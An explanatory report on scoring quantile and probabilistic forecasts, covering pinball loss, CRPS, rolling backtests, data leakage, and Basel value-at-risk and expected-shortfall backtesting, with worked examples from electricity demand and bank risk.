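# Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with quantile losses and rolling backtests

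## Quantile forecasts, the loss that scores them, and the rolling backtest

A probabilistic forecast gives the range of values a future quantity could take and how likely each one is, whereas a point forecast gives a single number. Central banks publish probabilistic forecasts of inflation, and weather services and financial risk managers also rely on probabilistic forecasts. Electricity traders and retailers use them too, and their decisions often depend less on the most likely outcome than on how far the actual outcome could be from it.

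A probabilistic forecast is hard to judge afterwards because the forecast is a distribution, the outcome is a single number, and nobody observes the distribution that the outcome came from. Forecasters mostly handle this with two tools. The first is a loss function for quantiles, which goes back to Koenker and Bassett's 1978 work on quantile regression. The second is the rolling backtest, in which the analyst runs a forecasting method at a series of past dates, withholds all later data each time, and scores the resulting forecasts.

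### One forecast for tomorrow

Suppose a town's electricity utility forecasts tomorrow's peak demand with three quantiles: 60 megawatts at level 0.1, 80 at level 0.5 and 100 at level 0.9. The quantile at level q is the value below which the outcome should fall with probability q, so the utility forecasts a 10% chance that peak demand will be below 60 megawatts, a 50% chance that it will be below 80 (the median) and a 90% chance that it will be below 100. The range from 60 to 100 is an 80% prediction interval. The quantiles at all levels between 0 and 1 give the full predictive distribution, written as a function F, where F(x) is the probability that the outcome is x or less. The quantile at level q is the x for which F(x) = q.

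A good probabilistic forecast is calibrated and sharp. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define calibration as statistical consistency between the forecasts and the outcomes. For example, over many days, demand should fall below the 0.9 quantile about 90% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distribution is, regardless of the outcome. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

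Analysts usually check calibration through coverage, the share of outcomes that land inside an interval or below a quantile. Coverage is a weak test on its own, as a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centred on μ with standard deviation 1. An "ideal" forecaster knew μ and issued exactly that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and issued the same long-run distribution every time. Two more forecasters knew μ but distorted it in different ways. The 90% intervals of all four covered between 89.5% and 90.7% of outcomes, so their coverage hardly differed. Yet the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 wide on average, and the climatological forecaster's were 4.65.

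### The pinball loss

A score that takes in calibration and sharpness together needs to charge for misses and for width. The pinball loss (or quantile loss) does it one quantile at a time. For a forecast x of the quantile at level q, and an outcome y:

loss = q × (y − x) when the outcome is above the forecast

loss = (1 − q) × (x − y) when the outcome is below it

The utility's 0.9 quantile forecast is 100 megawatts. If demand reaches 120, the forecast was 20 too low and the loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If demand is 80, the forecast was 20 too high and the loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. For errors of the same size, the loss is nine times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high. At level 0.5, errors in both directions get equal weight, and the loss is half the absolute error.

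The lopsided weights look arbitrary until one works out which forecast they favour. Suppose the outcome really follows the distribution F, and consider raising the forecast x by one small unit. With probability 1 − F(x) the outcome lies above the forecast, and the move saves q. With probability F(x) the outcome lies below, and the move costs 1 − q. The expected change is

(1 − q) × F(x) − q × (1 − F(x)) = F(x) − q

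The slope of the expected loss at forecast x is F(x) − q, which is negative while F(x) is below q and positive once F(x) exceeds q. Because F never decreases, the expected loss falls as the forecast rises towards the true quantile, where F(x) = q, and increases beyond it. For example, if 100 megawatts is actually the 0.8 quantile, the slope there at level 0.9 is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so raising the forecast by one megawatt would reduce the expected loss by roughly 0.1.

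The expected loss is nearly flat around its minimum. If demand follows a normal distribution with the utility's three quantiles, its standard deviation is about 15.6 megawatts and the expected loss at level 0.9 is about 2.7. Misplacing that quantile by 5 megawatts raises the expected loss by only about 5%, while the loss on any one day can range from zero to 18 or more. Small errors in a quantile are therefore hard to detect from a few days of losses.

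### What a proper score rewards

The property just derived is called propriety. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster cannot expect a better score by reporting anything other than the distribution she believes in, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. They treat scores as rewards to maximise. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most later work reverses the sign and treats scores as penalties. This report follows that convention, so lower scores are better.

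An improper score can look reasonable and still reward false certainty. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion that adds the variance of the forecast to the squared error of its mean, which seems to penalise both vagueness and inaccuracy. But the stated variance adds to the penalty whatever the outcome, so the forecaster does best by stating a variance of zero, even when uncertain. Coverage can be manipulated more crudely. A forecaster can achieve 90% coverage while telling the utility nothing, by issuing an interval from zero to infinity on nine days out of ten and one that is sure to miss on the tenth.

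Propriety concerns expected scores and assumes forecasters who care only about them. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) points out that a risk-averse expert paid according to a proper quantile score need not report true quantiles. All proper scores rank the true distribution first in expectation. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) stresses that the ranking of imperfect forecasts depends on the score, and all forecasts in practice are imperfect. Many proper scores exist even for a single quantile. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the pinball loss remains proper if one first applies any non-decreasing transformation, such as the logarithm, to both the forecast and the outcome. On a logarithmic scale, a 20-megawatt miss counts for more in a village than in a city, so two analysts who both use proper scores correctly can disagree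 about which model is better.

### From a few levels to the whole distribution

Scoring a full distribution means averaging the pinball loss over all levels. Twice that average is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which has an equivalent definition in terms of F:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx = 2 × ∫ (pinball loss at level q) dq

The first integral runs over all values x and measures the squared gap between the forecast's curve F and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y. The second runs over quantile levels from 0 to 1. The factor of two puts point forecasts and probabilistic forecasts on the same scale, in the units of the outcome. If the forecast is a single number, all its quantiles coincide and the pinball loss averages to half the absolute error, so doubling it gives the absolute error. Some papers and software omit the factor, so one published loss may be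 half the size of another only because they use different conventions.

In the simulation with four forecasters, the CRPS distinguished between them where coverage could not. The mean CRPS was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 and 0.63 for the two distorted ones, and 0.78 for the climatological one.

Integrating exactly over every level is generally hard, as *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) notes, so in practice people average over a grid, and the choice of grid affects the score. For a perfectly calibrated normal forecast with standard deviation 1, the expected CRPS is 0.564. Twice the average pinball loss over the nine levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on to 0.9 is 0.617 for the same forecast, because the grid omits the outer levels, where the expected loss is small. The five levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95 give 0.496. *Distribution accuracy measures*, a documentation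 page for the R forecasting package fabletools, lists those five as the default levels for its quantile score and 1,000 quantiles as the default for its CRPS. A comparison between models is sound on any of these grids, provided that every model is scored on the same one.

The nine-level grid also doesn't score the forecast's tails, below level 0.1 and above level 0.9. If two forecasts agree on all nine quantiles, with 100 megawatts at level 0.9, they get the same score whatever the outcome, even if one puts the 0.99 quantile at 110 and the other puts it at 300. An outcome of 300 would give both a large loss, since the loss grows with the distance from 100, but the forecast that had allowed for it would get no credit. Anyone who sizes a flood wall or a bank's capital needs the levels beyond 0.9 and has to score them explicitly. Moving to the complete CRPS helps only a little, because the tails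 contribute little to it. For the calibrated normal forecast, the levels below 0.1 and above 0.9 make up a fifth of all levels but contribute only 7% of the expected score.

### Too narrow, too wide, and about right

An example shows how the pinball loss weighs the width of a forecast interval against outcomes that fall outside it. Suppose peak demand on ten days, sorted by size, was 55, 65, 70, 75, 78, 82, 85, 90, 95 and 105 megawatts. Three forecasters each repeat their own quantiles every day, and all three set the median at 80 megawatts.

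| Forecast | Quantiles at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | Days inside the 80% interval | Mean loss at 0.1 | Mean loss at 0.5 | Mean loss at 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 72, 80, 88 | 4 of 10 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.17 |
| About right | 60, 80, 100 | 8 of 10 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Too wide | 40, 80, 120 | 10 of 10 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 4.57 |

The too-wide forecast ranks last even though demand always falls within its range. Its 0.9 quantile is far above demand, so it has a moderate loss at that level every day. The too-narrow forecast's loss at the 0.9 level is very small on ordinary days but 15.3 on the day demand reached 105, close to half of its ten-day total for that level.

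Without the two extreme days, 55 and 105, the too-narrow forecast has a total loss of 15.4 at level 0.9 over the remaining eight days, and the well-calibrated one has 16.0. The totals are the same at level 0.1, so the too-narrow forecast scores better at both levels. A test period without extreme days favors forecasts that make no allowance for them, which is a good reason to check coverage as well as loss and to distrust a ranking based on a quiet month.

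The average width of the intervals can also mislead. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 steps of a process whose volatility changes from one step to the next, and compared three ways of building 95% intervals. All three covered very nearly 95% of outcomes. One method produced the narrowest intervals on average, 3.79 against 4.00 for the intervals from the true distribution, but its intervals shrank to nothing exactly when the process was most volatile. It therefore had a worse penalty, 10.64 against 9.55, on a score that adds up the pinball losses at the two ends of the interval and rescales them.

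### Why a loss needs a rival

An average loss of 3.57 megawatts carries no verdict. It could be superb for a town with erratic industry and poor for one where demand hardly moves. It would also be a thousand times larger in kilowatts. Gneiting and Raftery give the rule: scores of competing forecasts are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because otherwise the difference mixes the skill of the forecaster with how predictable the situations were. A model that skips the hard days, or starts its test in a calmer year, will have a lower loss and deserve no praise for it. (For comparisons across many series, analysts also divide each loss by the series' own typical error, as the organisers of the M5 sales competition did.)

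Forecasters usually compare a model with a deliberately simple baseline. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last season, such as the same hour yesterday or the same month last year. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, a long guide to evaluation pitfalls, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) insist on such baselines with good reason. When a series is a random walk, so that each value is the last one plus unpredictable noise, the naive forecast is in theory the best point forecast, and any model that beats it on a test has been lucky. Wind speeds and share prices are close to random walks. Hewamalage and colleagues also warn that a naive forecast looks impressive when plotted over the actual series, because it is the same curve shifted by one step.

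A naive forecast needs a spread to be competitive on pinball loss. In a study of wind speed two hours ahead, Gneiting and colleagues used the latest observation as the naive forecast, added each of its 19 most recent errors to it, and treated the results as the predictive distribution. The same method works for a seasonal naive forecast.

A skill score is one minus the ratio of the model's average loss to the baseline's. If the seasonal naive forecast has an average loss of 5.0 on the ten days above, the well-calibrated forecast has a skill of 1 − 3.57/5.0, or about 0.29. Zero means the model is no better than the baseline, and negative values mean it is worse. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, because the baseline's loss in the denominator also depends on the outcomes. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for one such score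 on yes-or-no events, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so the problem mainly affects short tests.

### The rolling backtest, step by step

All of this requires past forecasts. A new model has none, so the backtest produces them. Suppose the town has 730 days of demand data and the utility wants forecasts for each of the next seven days.

1. Fix the horizon, the number of steps ahead that each forecast reaches: here, seven days.
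2. Put the first forecast origin at day 365. The method may use days 1 to 365 and nothing later.
3. Forecast days 366 to 372 at every quantile level, and store the forecasts.
4. Move the origin forward by a fixed number of days, the stride. With a stride of seven the next origin is day 372. Repeat until too few days remain for a full horizon.
5. Compute the pinball losses against the recorded demand, and average them, both overall and separately for one day ahead, two days ahead and so on.

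This yields 52 origins, the last of them on day 722, and 364 scored days. The alternative is a fixed origin, with one forecast from one date. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this is quick and suits competitions because it keeps the test data hidden. For a single series, however, it gives only one forecast per step ahead, and the result may reflect whatever happened that week, such as the Christmas rush. Tashman (2000), the first formal analysis of these design choices, concluded that rolling origins, re-estimated coefficients and several test periods make tests on individual series more efficient and reliable.

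The stride determines how many forecasts there are and how much they overlap. With a stride of one day, the example has 359 origins and 2,513 daily forecasts, almost seven times as many. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting library, recommends a stride of one as the most comprehensive choice. But most days are now the target of seven overlapping forecasts, so one freak day produces seven large errors. The average becomes steadier, but by far less than the number of forecasts suggests. An analyst who treats the 2,513 errors as independent in a statistical test will be much too confident.

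At each origin, the training window can expand, always starting at day 1, or slide, covering a constant length such as the last 365 days. An expanding window suits short series, while a sliding window drops old data that may no longer be relevant. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that running the usual tests repeatedly over different window lengths can amount to data snooping, because with enough tries one length will make the model look good. They propose tests that cover a range of lengths at once.

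The analyst also decides whether to refit the model at each origin (recalibrating, in Tashman's terms) or to keep its parameters and only feed it the newer data (updating). According to Hewamalage and colleagues, refitting is normal for small statistical models, while users of machine learning models mostly update and only occasionally retrain, because retraining takes more computation. Either approach is legitimate, but the backtest should copy what the utility would do in service. A model that is refitted every day in the test but every quarter in service will perform worse than the backtest suggested.

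### Keeping a period for the final score

Choosing a model or its settings by backtest loss, and then reporting the winning loss as the expected error, makes the model look too accurate, because it won partly by luck on those dates. The remedy is to make the choice on an earlier part of the timeline, then score the chosen model once on a later part.

*EasyResearch* (Hassanat and Altarawneh, 2026) describes software that works this way. It compares models at up to five origins in roughly the first 80% of a series and keeps the rest for a final score. On 526 months of carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa, it compared twelve models and two naive rules over the first 418 months. The winner's error relative to a naive forecast's was 0.365, and another candidate's was 0.367. That gap was so small compared with the variation between origins, 0.251, that the choice of winner was close to arbitrary.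 The winner's error in the final period happened to be close to the estimate, at 0.368.

The largest measurement of the harm from careless selection comes from outside forecasting. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran 2,047 ordinary classification datasets through a correct procedure and through versions with one deliberate fault each. The results were measured in AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Picking the best of several model configurations by their test results inflated AUC by 0.040 on average, and picking the luckiest of ten random seeds inflated it by 0.045. The effect of seeds vanished at around 5,000 rows. Many forecasting projects have only a few dozen origins, so they are in the range where selection does the most damage.

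### Why shuffling fails

In most of machine learning, the standard way to estimate error is random cross-validation, which shuffles the data, splits it into, for example, five parts, and tests on each part a model trained on the other four. On a time series, this trains the model on days that come after the ones it has to predict. If Tuesday is in the test part, Monday and Wednesday are probably in the training part, and a flexible model can score well by interpolating between them. A real forecast of Tuesday can't do this because Wednesday's data doesn't exist yet. Shuffling also spreads any drift or change of level evenly over the training and test data, so the test doesn't measure how the model performs in conditions absent from its training data.

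Hassanat and Altarawneh measured the effect of shuffling on 15 series, holding out the last 30% of each. Shuffled cross-validation gave error estimates that were 19% too low on average. Estimates from the rolling design with a final period were within 1.5% of the true error on average, but individual estimates were about as far off as the shuffled ones, typically by a factor of nearly 1.5. With only 15 series, the difference in bias was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). The effect on model choice is more persuasive. They also ran five random walks as controls, for which the naive rule of repeating the last value is the best possible forecast. Shuffled cross-validation selected a machine learning model on all five, and each did worse than the naive rule on the held-out data. The rolling comparison selected the naive rule on four of them.

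Random cross-validation, which shuffles the data, can still be valid for time series. In their guide, Hewamalage and colleagues draw on earlier work involving Bergmeir to argue that it is valid if the model predicts only from a fixed number of recent values, the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time), and the model captures the pattern well enough that its errors are uncorrelated. Under these conditions, the windows carry no information about one another. Random cross-validation also makes better use of scarce data, and they recommend it for short series, after a check for leftover correlation in the errors. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) compared a wide set of estimation methods on real series, and according to the guide, the methods that keep the order of time did better on non-stationary data. Hewamalage and colleagues object that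 the models in that comparison had no way to handle non-stationarity. The conditions for random cross-validation are demanding, and the rolling backtest is the safer default for anyone who cannot check them.

Even a carefully run backtest will understate the error of future forecasts if the world changes abruptly after the last recorded day in a way with no precedent in the data.

### How the future leaks into a backtest

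A backtest that splits the data in strict time order can still use future values if the data were processed before the split. Smoothing is the simplest case. Suppose an analyst replaces each day's demand with the average of the day before, the day itself and the day after, before starting the backtest. Demand was 80 yesterday and 80 today, and will be 110 tomorrow. Today's smoothed value is (80 + 80 + 110)/3 = 90. A model that also has the raw values can compute 3 × 90 − 80 − 80 = 110 and forecast tomorrow perfectly. Even without the raw values, a model can detect tomorrow's rise from the jump in the smoothed series.

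Decomposition is a common source of the same leak. Many forecasting papers use a signal-processing method to break a series into slow and fast components, then forecast each component separately. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites fifteen works that decompose the entire series before splitting the components into training and test data. It also cites Wang and Wu's observation that adding one new data point significantly changes the components already computed for the past. The components on the last training day therefore depend on the test data. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves this for one common method, the empirical wavelet transform, by showing that each component at a given month is a weighted sum in which later months have non-zero weight.

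The solution is to redo the decomposition at every forecast origin, using only the data available at that point. *VMDNet* (2025), on electricity demand, decomposes each input window separately, and *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) uses a walk-forward variant for the same purpose. Both methods take more computing time, which may be one reason the shortcut is still used.

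Normalising is a milder version of the problem. Dividing a growing series by its overall maximum gives the model information, on day 365, about how far the series is below its eventual peak. In Roth's classification experiments, fitting the scaling on all the data changed AUC by at most 0.005, but this is not evidence that the leak is harmless in a growing series. The rows of those datasets came in no particular order, so the training and test rows had similar means. In a series with a trend the means differ, and that difference is what the model has to forecast.

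Other leaks come from timing. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a next-day model that uses summary statistics of the whole current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so staff who work from nine to five would only get the forecast on the day it predicts. Hewamalage and colleagues also warn about training one model on many series that cover different dates. The spring of 2020 may be in the training data for one series and the test data for another, so the model is tested on a period when it has already been trained on the COVID-19 shock.

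Careful people miss mistakes of this sort. *4Cast Lab* (2026) describes a step-by-step review of a forecasting app's pipeline by its own developers. They found that they could not call the validation stage leakage-safe without qualification, although the final test set had never been involved. None of the affected steps had been active in their published experiments, and a rerun of a sample reproduced the earlier results exactly.

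Hassanat and Altarawneh's software includes an automated test that changes every value after the forecast origin and runs each model again. If any forecast changes, the model is using information from the future. Any team can write this test in an afternoon, and it detects leakage through smoothing, decomposition and scaling. It cannot detect leakage that occurs because developers chose a model by its results on those same dates, or because the model's pretraining data already contained the series.

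## Bank risk limits: testing one quantile on 250 days

A bank that trades bonds, currencies and shares has to hold capital against possible losses. The usual measure of this risk is value at risk, or VaR. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is £10 million, the bank forecasts a 99% chance that tomorrow's loss will be £10 million or less. VaR is therefore a quantile forecast at level 0.99, with losses counted as positive and profits as negative. Bank supervisors evaluate VaR forecasts by counting exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeded VaR, rather than by using the pinball loss.

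### The Basel backtest

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for bank capital, which each jurisdiction writes into its own law. The committee's *MAR32 Internal models approach* contains the test for banks that calculate their capital with their own models. The bank compares its one-day 99% VaR with its results over the last 250 trading days, about a year. This is a rolling backtest with 250 origins and a horizon and stride of one day, so no two forecasts share a target day.

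Zero to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (yellow in older documents), and ten or more in the red zone. The bank multiplies its modelled capital requirement by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 at five exceptions rising to 1.92 at nine, and by 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model. The bank counts exceptions twice, once with its actual profits and losses and once with those it would have made if it had left the previous evening's positions unchanged, and the higher count applies. A day with missing figures counts as an exception.

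This version of the test is part of the fundamental review of the trading book (FRTB), a reform that is only partly in force. According to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026), the European Commission announced in June 2026 that it would wait to see how the US and Britain implement the reform. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that the Bank of Montreal and UBS already operate under FRTB, but that both chose the standardised approach, a set of formulas fixed by regulators, over their own models. Wilkes (2026), in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*, describes an October workshop on possible changes to other parts of the European rules, including a test of whether a bank's risk model reproduces its trading desks' profits and losses.

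### What 250 days can detect

If the model is correct, every day has a 1% chance of an exception, however much the markets or the bank's positions change. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, note that for one-day forecasts the number of exceptions then follows a binomial distribution, with essentially no assumptions about how losses behave:

probability of k exceptions = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

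Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. A correct model has an expected 2.5 exceptions. Its chance of having none is 0.99^250, or 8.1%, and its chances of having zero to four add up to 89.2%, so it leaves the green zone in 10.8% of years. For a model with twice the permitted exception rate, 0.02 replaces 0.01 in the formula, and the chances of zero to four exceptions add up to 43.9%. The Basel Committee's *MAR99 Guidance on use of the internal models approach* tabulates these probabilities, which give the following chances of landing in each zone.

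| True share of days with an exception | Expected exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real fault. Against a model that produces exceptions at twice the permitted rate, the green-zone limit has a power of 56%. A stricter or looser limit reduces one error only by increasing the other. With a limit of seven exceptions, false alarms would fall to 1.4%, but the faulty model would pass 76.4% of the time. The Committee gives this trade-off as its reason for having three zones. More data would reduce both errors, but getting both down to about 5% takes about 1,600 trading days, or more than six years, and few trading books or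 models stay the same for that long.

The limits for individual trading desks are much looser. A desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. By the Committee's probabilities, a desk whose exceptions at the 99% level occur at four times the intended 1% rate would stay within the limit of 12 in 79.5% of years.

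The capital multipliers are set as if the observed exception rate were the model's true rate. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that VaR covers 98% of days instead of 99%. Under a normal distribution, the 99% quantile is about 1.13 times the 98% quantile, and five exceptions raise the multiplier by the same factor, from 1.50 to 1.70. The extra capital would therefore roughly compensate for a model whose true coverage was 98%. But a bank with a correct model that has five exceptions by chance must hold the same extra capital.

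### Two formal tests of exceptions

Economists have turned the count into a significance test. Kupiec's coverage test, from 1995, compares how probable the observed exceptions are under the promised rate p and under the rate that actually occurred. With x exceptions in n days, the statistic is

LR = 2 × [x ln(x/n) + (n − x) ln(1 − x/n) − x ln p − (n − x) ln(1 − p)]

where a term with x = 0 in front counts as zero. If the model is correct and n is large, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For 250 days and p = 0.01, five exceptions give 1.96, six give 3.56 and seven give 5.50. Zero exceptions give 5.03, so the test also rejects a model for being too cautious. Supervisors have no objection to caution, and their own test is one-sided.

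The approximation is poor when only 2.5 exceptions are expected. Kupiec's test rejects a correct model in 9.5% of years, mostly years with no exceptions, and it detects a doubled exception rate in only about 24% of years.

Neither the Basel count nor the result of Kupiec's test depends on when the exceptions happened. A bank that is slow to raise its VaR when markets become turbulent may have four exceptions in one week and none for the rest of the year. Its count is acceptable even though its capital is too low when losses are likely. Christoffersen (1998) therefore required the chance of an exception to be 1% every day, given everything known the evening before. His independence test checks one consequence of this requirement, that an exception today should not make one tomorrow more likely.

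The test sorts the pairs of consecutive days into four groups. Let a be the number of quiet days followed by another quiet day, b quiet days followed by an exception, c exceptions followed by a quiet day, and d exceptions followed by another exception. The share of exceptions is b/(a + b) after quiet days, d/(c + d) after exceptions, and (b + d)/(a + b + c + d) overall. The statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from using the two separate shares instead of the overall one:

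LR = 2 × [a ln(1 − s₀) + b ln s₀ + c ln(1 − s₁) + d ln s₁ − (a + c) ln(1 − s) − (b + d) ln s]

where s₀, s₁ and s are the three shares in the order given. The threshold is again 3.84. Suppose four exceptions fall on four consecutive days in the middle of the year. Kupiec's statistic is a harmless 0.77, but a = 244, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 3, and the independence statistic is 23.5. If the same four exceptions fall on alternate days, d is zero and the statistic drops to 0.13, although the cluster is nearly as tight. Adding the coverage and independence statistics gives a joint test with a threshold of 5.99.

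More general tests also use earlier exceptions and the level of VaR, but they can be unreliable with so few exceptions. In Nolde and Ziegel's simulation with 5,000 test days, a version that included past exceptions rejected every model at the 99% level, including the one that used the true process.

### How an uninformative forecast passes

A forecaster can pass both tests while ignoring everything that distinguishes one day from another. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) shows this with the ideal and climatological forecasters from the earlier simulation. The outcome is now a bank's loss in millions, and the bank can observe the mean of that loss, μ, the evening before. The ideal, or informed, forecaster sets VaR at μ + 2.33. The climatological, or uninformed, forecaster ignores μ. Losses across all days have a standard deviation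 of √2, so this forecaster sets VaR at 3.29 every day.

Losses exceed each forecast on exactly 1% of days in the long run, and the exceptions don't cluster because μ is new each evening. Each forecaster therefore has an 89.2% chance of a green year. But the constant limit of 3.29 is wrong nearly every day, because the true chance of a loss above it depends on μ. That chance is almost 10% when μ is 2 and practically zero when μ is −2.

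The pinball loss separates the two forecasters. For a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the expected loss at the correct 0.99 quantile is 0.0267 × s. This gives 0.0267 for the informed forecaster and 0.0377, or 41% more, for the uninformed one. The uninformed forecaster's constant VaR is needlessly high when μ is low, and each unit by which it exceeds the actual loss adds 0.01 to the pinball loss. When μ is high, losses above the VaR tend to be larger, and each unit of excess adds 0.99. Fissler and colleagues simulated 10,000 periods of 250 days. The informed model's average pinball loss was significantly lower in 88% of them and never significantly higher.

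More realistic forecasts produce the same problem. Nolde and Ziegel simulated a market whose volatility rises after large moves. A "magician" knew the true process, while three "historians" used the 99% quantile of the last 250, 500 or 1,000 days. Over 5,000 days, losses exceeded the magician's VaR 1.08% of the time and the 1,000-day historian's 0.96% of the time, so the historian was closer to the required 1%. Average pinball loss correctly ranked the magician first, with 0.0275 against the historian's 0.0302.

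### Testing one model or comparing two

Nolde and Ziegel distinguish traditional backtests, which test whether a model is calibrated, from comparative backtests, which use a loss function to test whether one model forecasts better than another. The comparison usually uses a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference in loss could be due to chance.

A supervisor can apply a calibration test to any bank without needing a rival model, knows the distribution of the result in advance, and gets a yes or no. A loss comparison can't replace this, since the better of two models may still be badly wrong. But many misspecified models also pass the calibration test, and the test doesn't reward a bank for improving a model that is already calibrated. Because the passing models imply different amounts of capital, a bank has a reason to pick the one that requires the least.

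Comparing models by loss rewards the improvement, because a model that correctly uses more information has a lower expected loss. It also lets the supervisor shift the burden of proof to the bank. Fissler and colleagues propose that a bank should pass only if its model is significantly better than a standard one, much as a new drug has to outperform an existing treatment. The bank fails if its model is significantly worse, and any result in between calls for further investigation.

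Supervisors have no standard model to compare a bank's forecasts with, because the existing standardised approach produces a capital figure and no quantile forecast. Nolde and Ziegel suggest that regulators adopt a flexible statistical model as the benchmark, and that banks first pass a calibration test and then be compared with the benchmark. This two-stage approach is sensible, but a year of data is too short for the comparison as well as for the calibration test. In 1,000 simulated series with 250 test days each, the forecaster who knew the true process had a lower loss than any given rival only about 70% of the time in most of the settings they tried. The rivals were reasonable models, harder to beat than a constant VaR. In one unusually calm sample, the true process ranked last of ten methods, and a model that wrongly assumed normal shocks ranked first. Nolde and Ziegel found that rankings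 needed at least 1,000 days to become reasonably stable.

### Expected shortfall

VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond it. Two banks can both have a VaR of £10 million, even if one would lose £11 million on a bad day and the other £100 million. Expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, or equivalently the average of VaR over all levels from 97.5% to 100%. For a normal distribution it is almost the same as the 99% VaR (2.34 standard deviations against 2.33), but it is larger when extreme losses are more common. The Basel Committee's *MAR33 Internal models approach* bases capital on expected shortfall, although the exception count still tests VaR. A model that estimates the 99% quantile correctly can therefore pass even if it produces far too little capital for the losses beyond it.

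Forecasts of expected shortfall cannot in general be compared directly, because expected shortfall is not elicitable. A quantity is elicitable if some loss function has its lowest expected value exactly when the forecaster reports the true value. Quantiles are elicitable through the pinball loss. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains that elicitability is needed to compare two models but not to test one.

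No loss function makes the true expected shortfall the best report for every distribution, as mixing two distributions shows. Suppose portfolio A always loses £10 million, while portfolio B loses £20 million with probability 1.25% and otherwise nothing. The expected shortfall in the worst 2.5% of cases is £10 million for both, since half of B's worst cases are losses of £20 million and half are zero. If a suitable loss function existed, £10 million would be the best report for each portfolio. Now let a coin toss decide which portfolio the bank holds. The expected value of the loss function is then the average of its expected values for A and B, so £10 million would still be the best report. But the worst 2.5% of cases now consist of £20 million losses with total probability 0.625% and £10 million losses with total probability 1.875%, so the true expected shortfall is £12.5 million. Quantiles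 avoid this problem, because if £10 million is the 0.99 quantile of two continuous distributions, it is also the 0.99 quantile of any mixture of them.

Fissler and Ziegel found the solution, which is to score expected shortfall together with VaR at the same level. For a VaR forecast v, an expected shortfall forecast e (which must be positive) and an actual loss x, one such score is

score = [v + max(x − v, 0)/0.025] / e + ln e − 1

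The expression in square brackets is the pinball loss divided by 0.025, plus x, which the forecaster cannot influence. Its expected value is therefore lowest when v is the true VaR, and that lowest value happens to equal the true expected shortfall. With v correct, the expected score is

(true expected shortfall)/e + ln e − 1

which is lowest when e is the true expected shortfall. If the true figure is £10 million, reporting 10 gives an expected score of 2.30, reporting 5 gives 2.61, and reporting 20 gives 2.50. Nolde and Ziegel recommend this version partly because a change of currency unit doesn't affect the difference between two models' scores. A poor joint score does not reveal which of the two forecasts was at fault.

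### Judging forecasts by the days that turned out badly

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging a risk model only on the days when extreme losses happened rewards alarmists. Choosing those days seems natural because capital exists for extreme losses. The public judges economists in the same way, and those who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis became famous.

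In their simulation, outcomes have an overall standard deviation of 1, and a third of their variance is predictable. One forecaster issues the correct distribution every time. An "extremist" has the same information but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the correct forecaster has a CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05, where lower is better. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist scores better, with 0.79 against 0.96.

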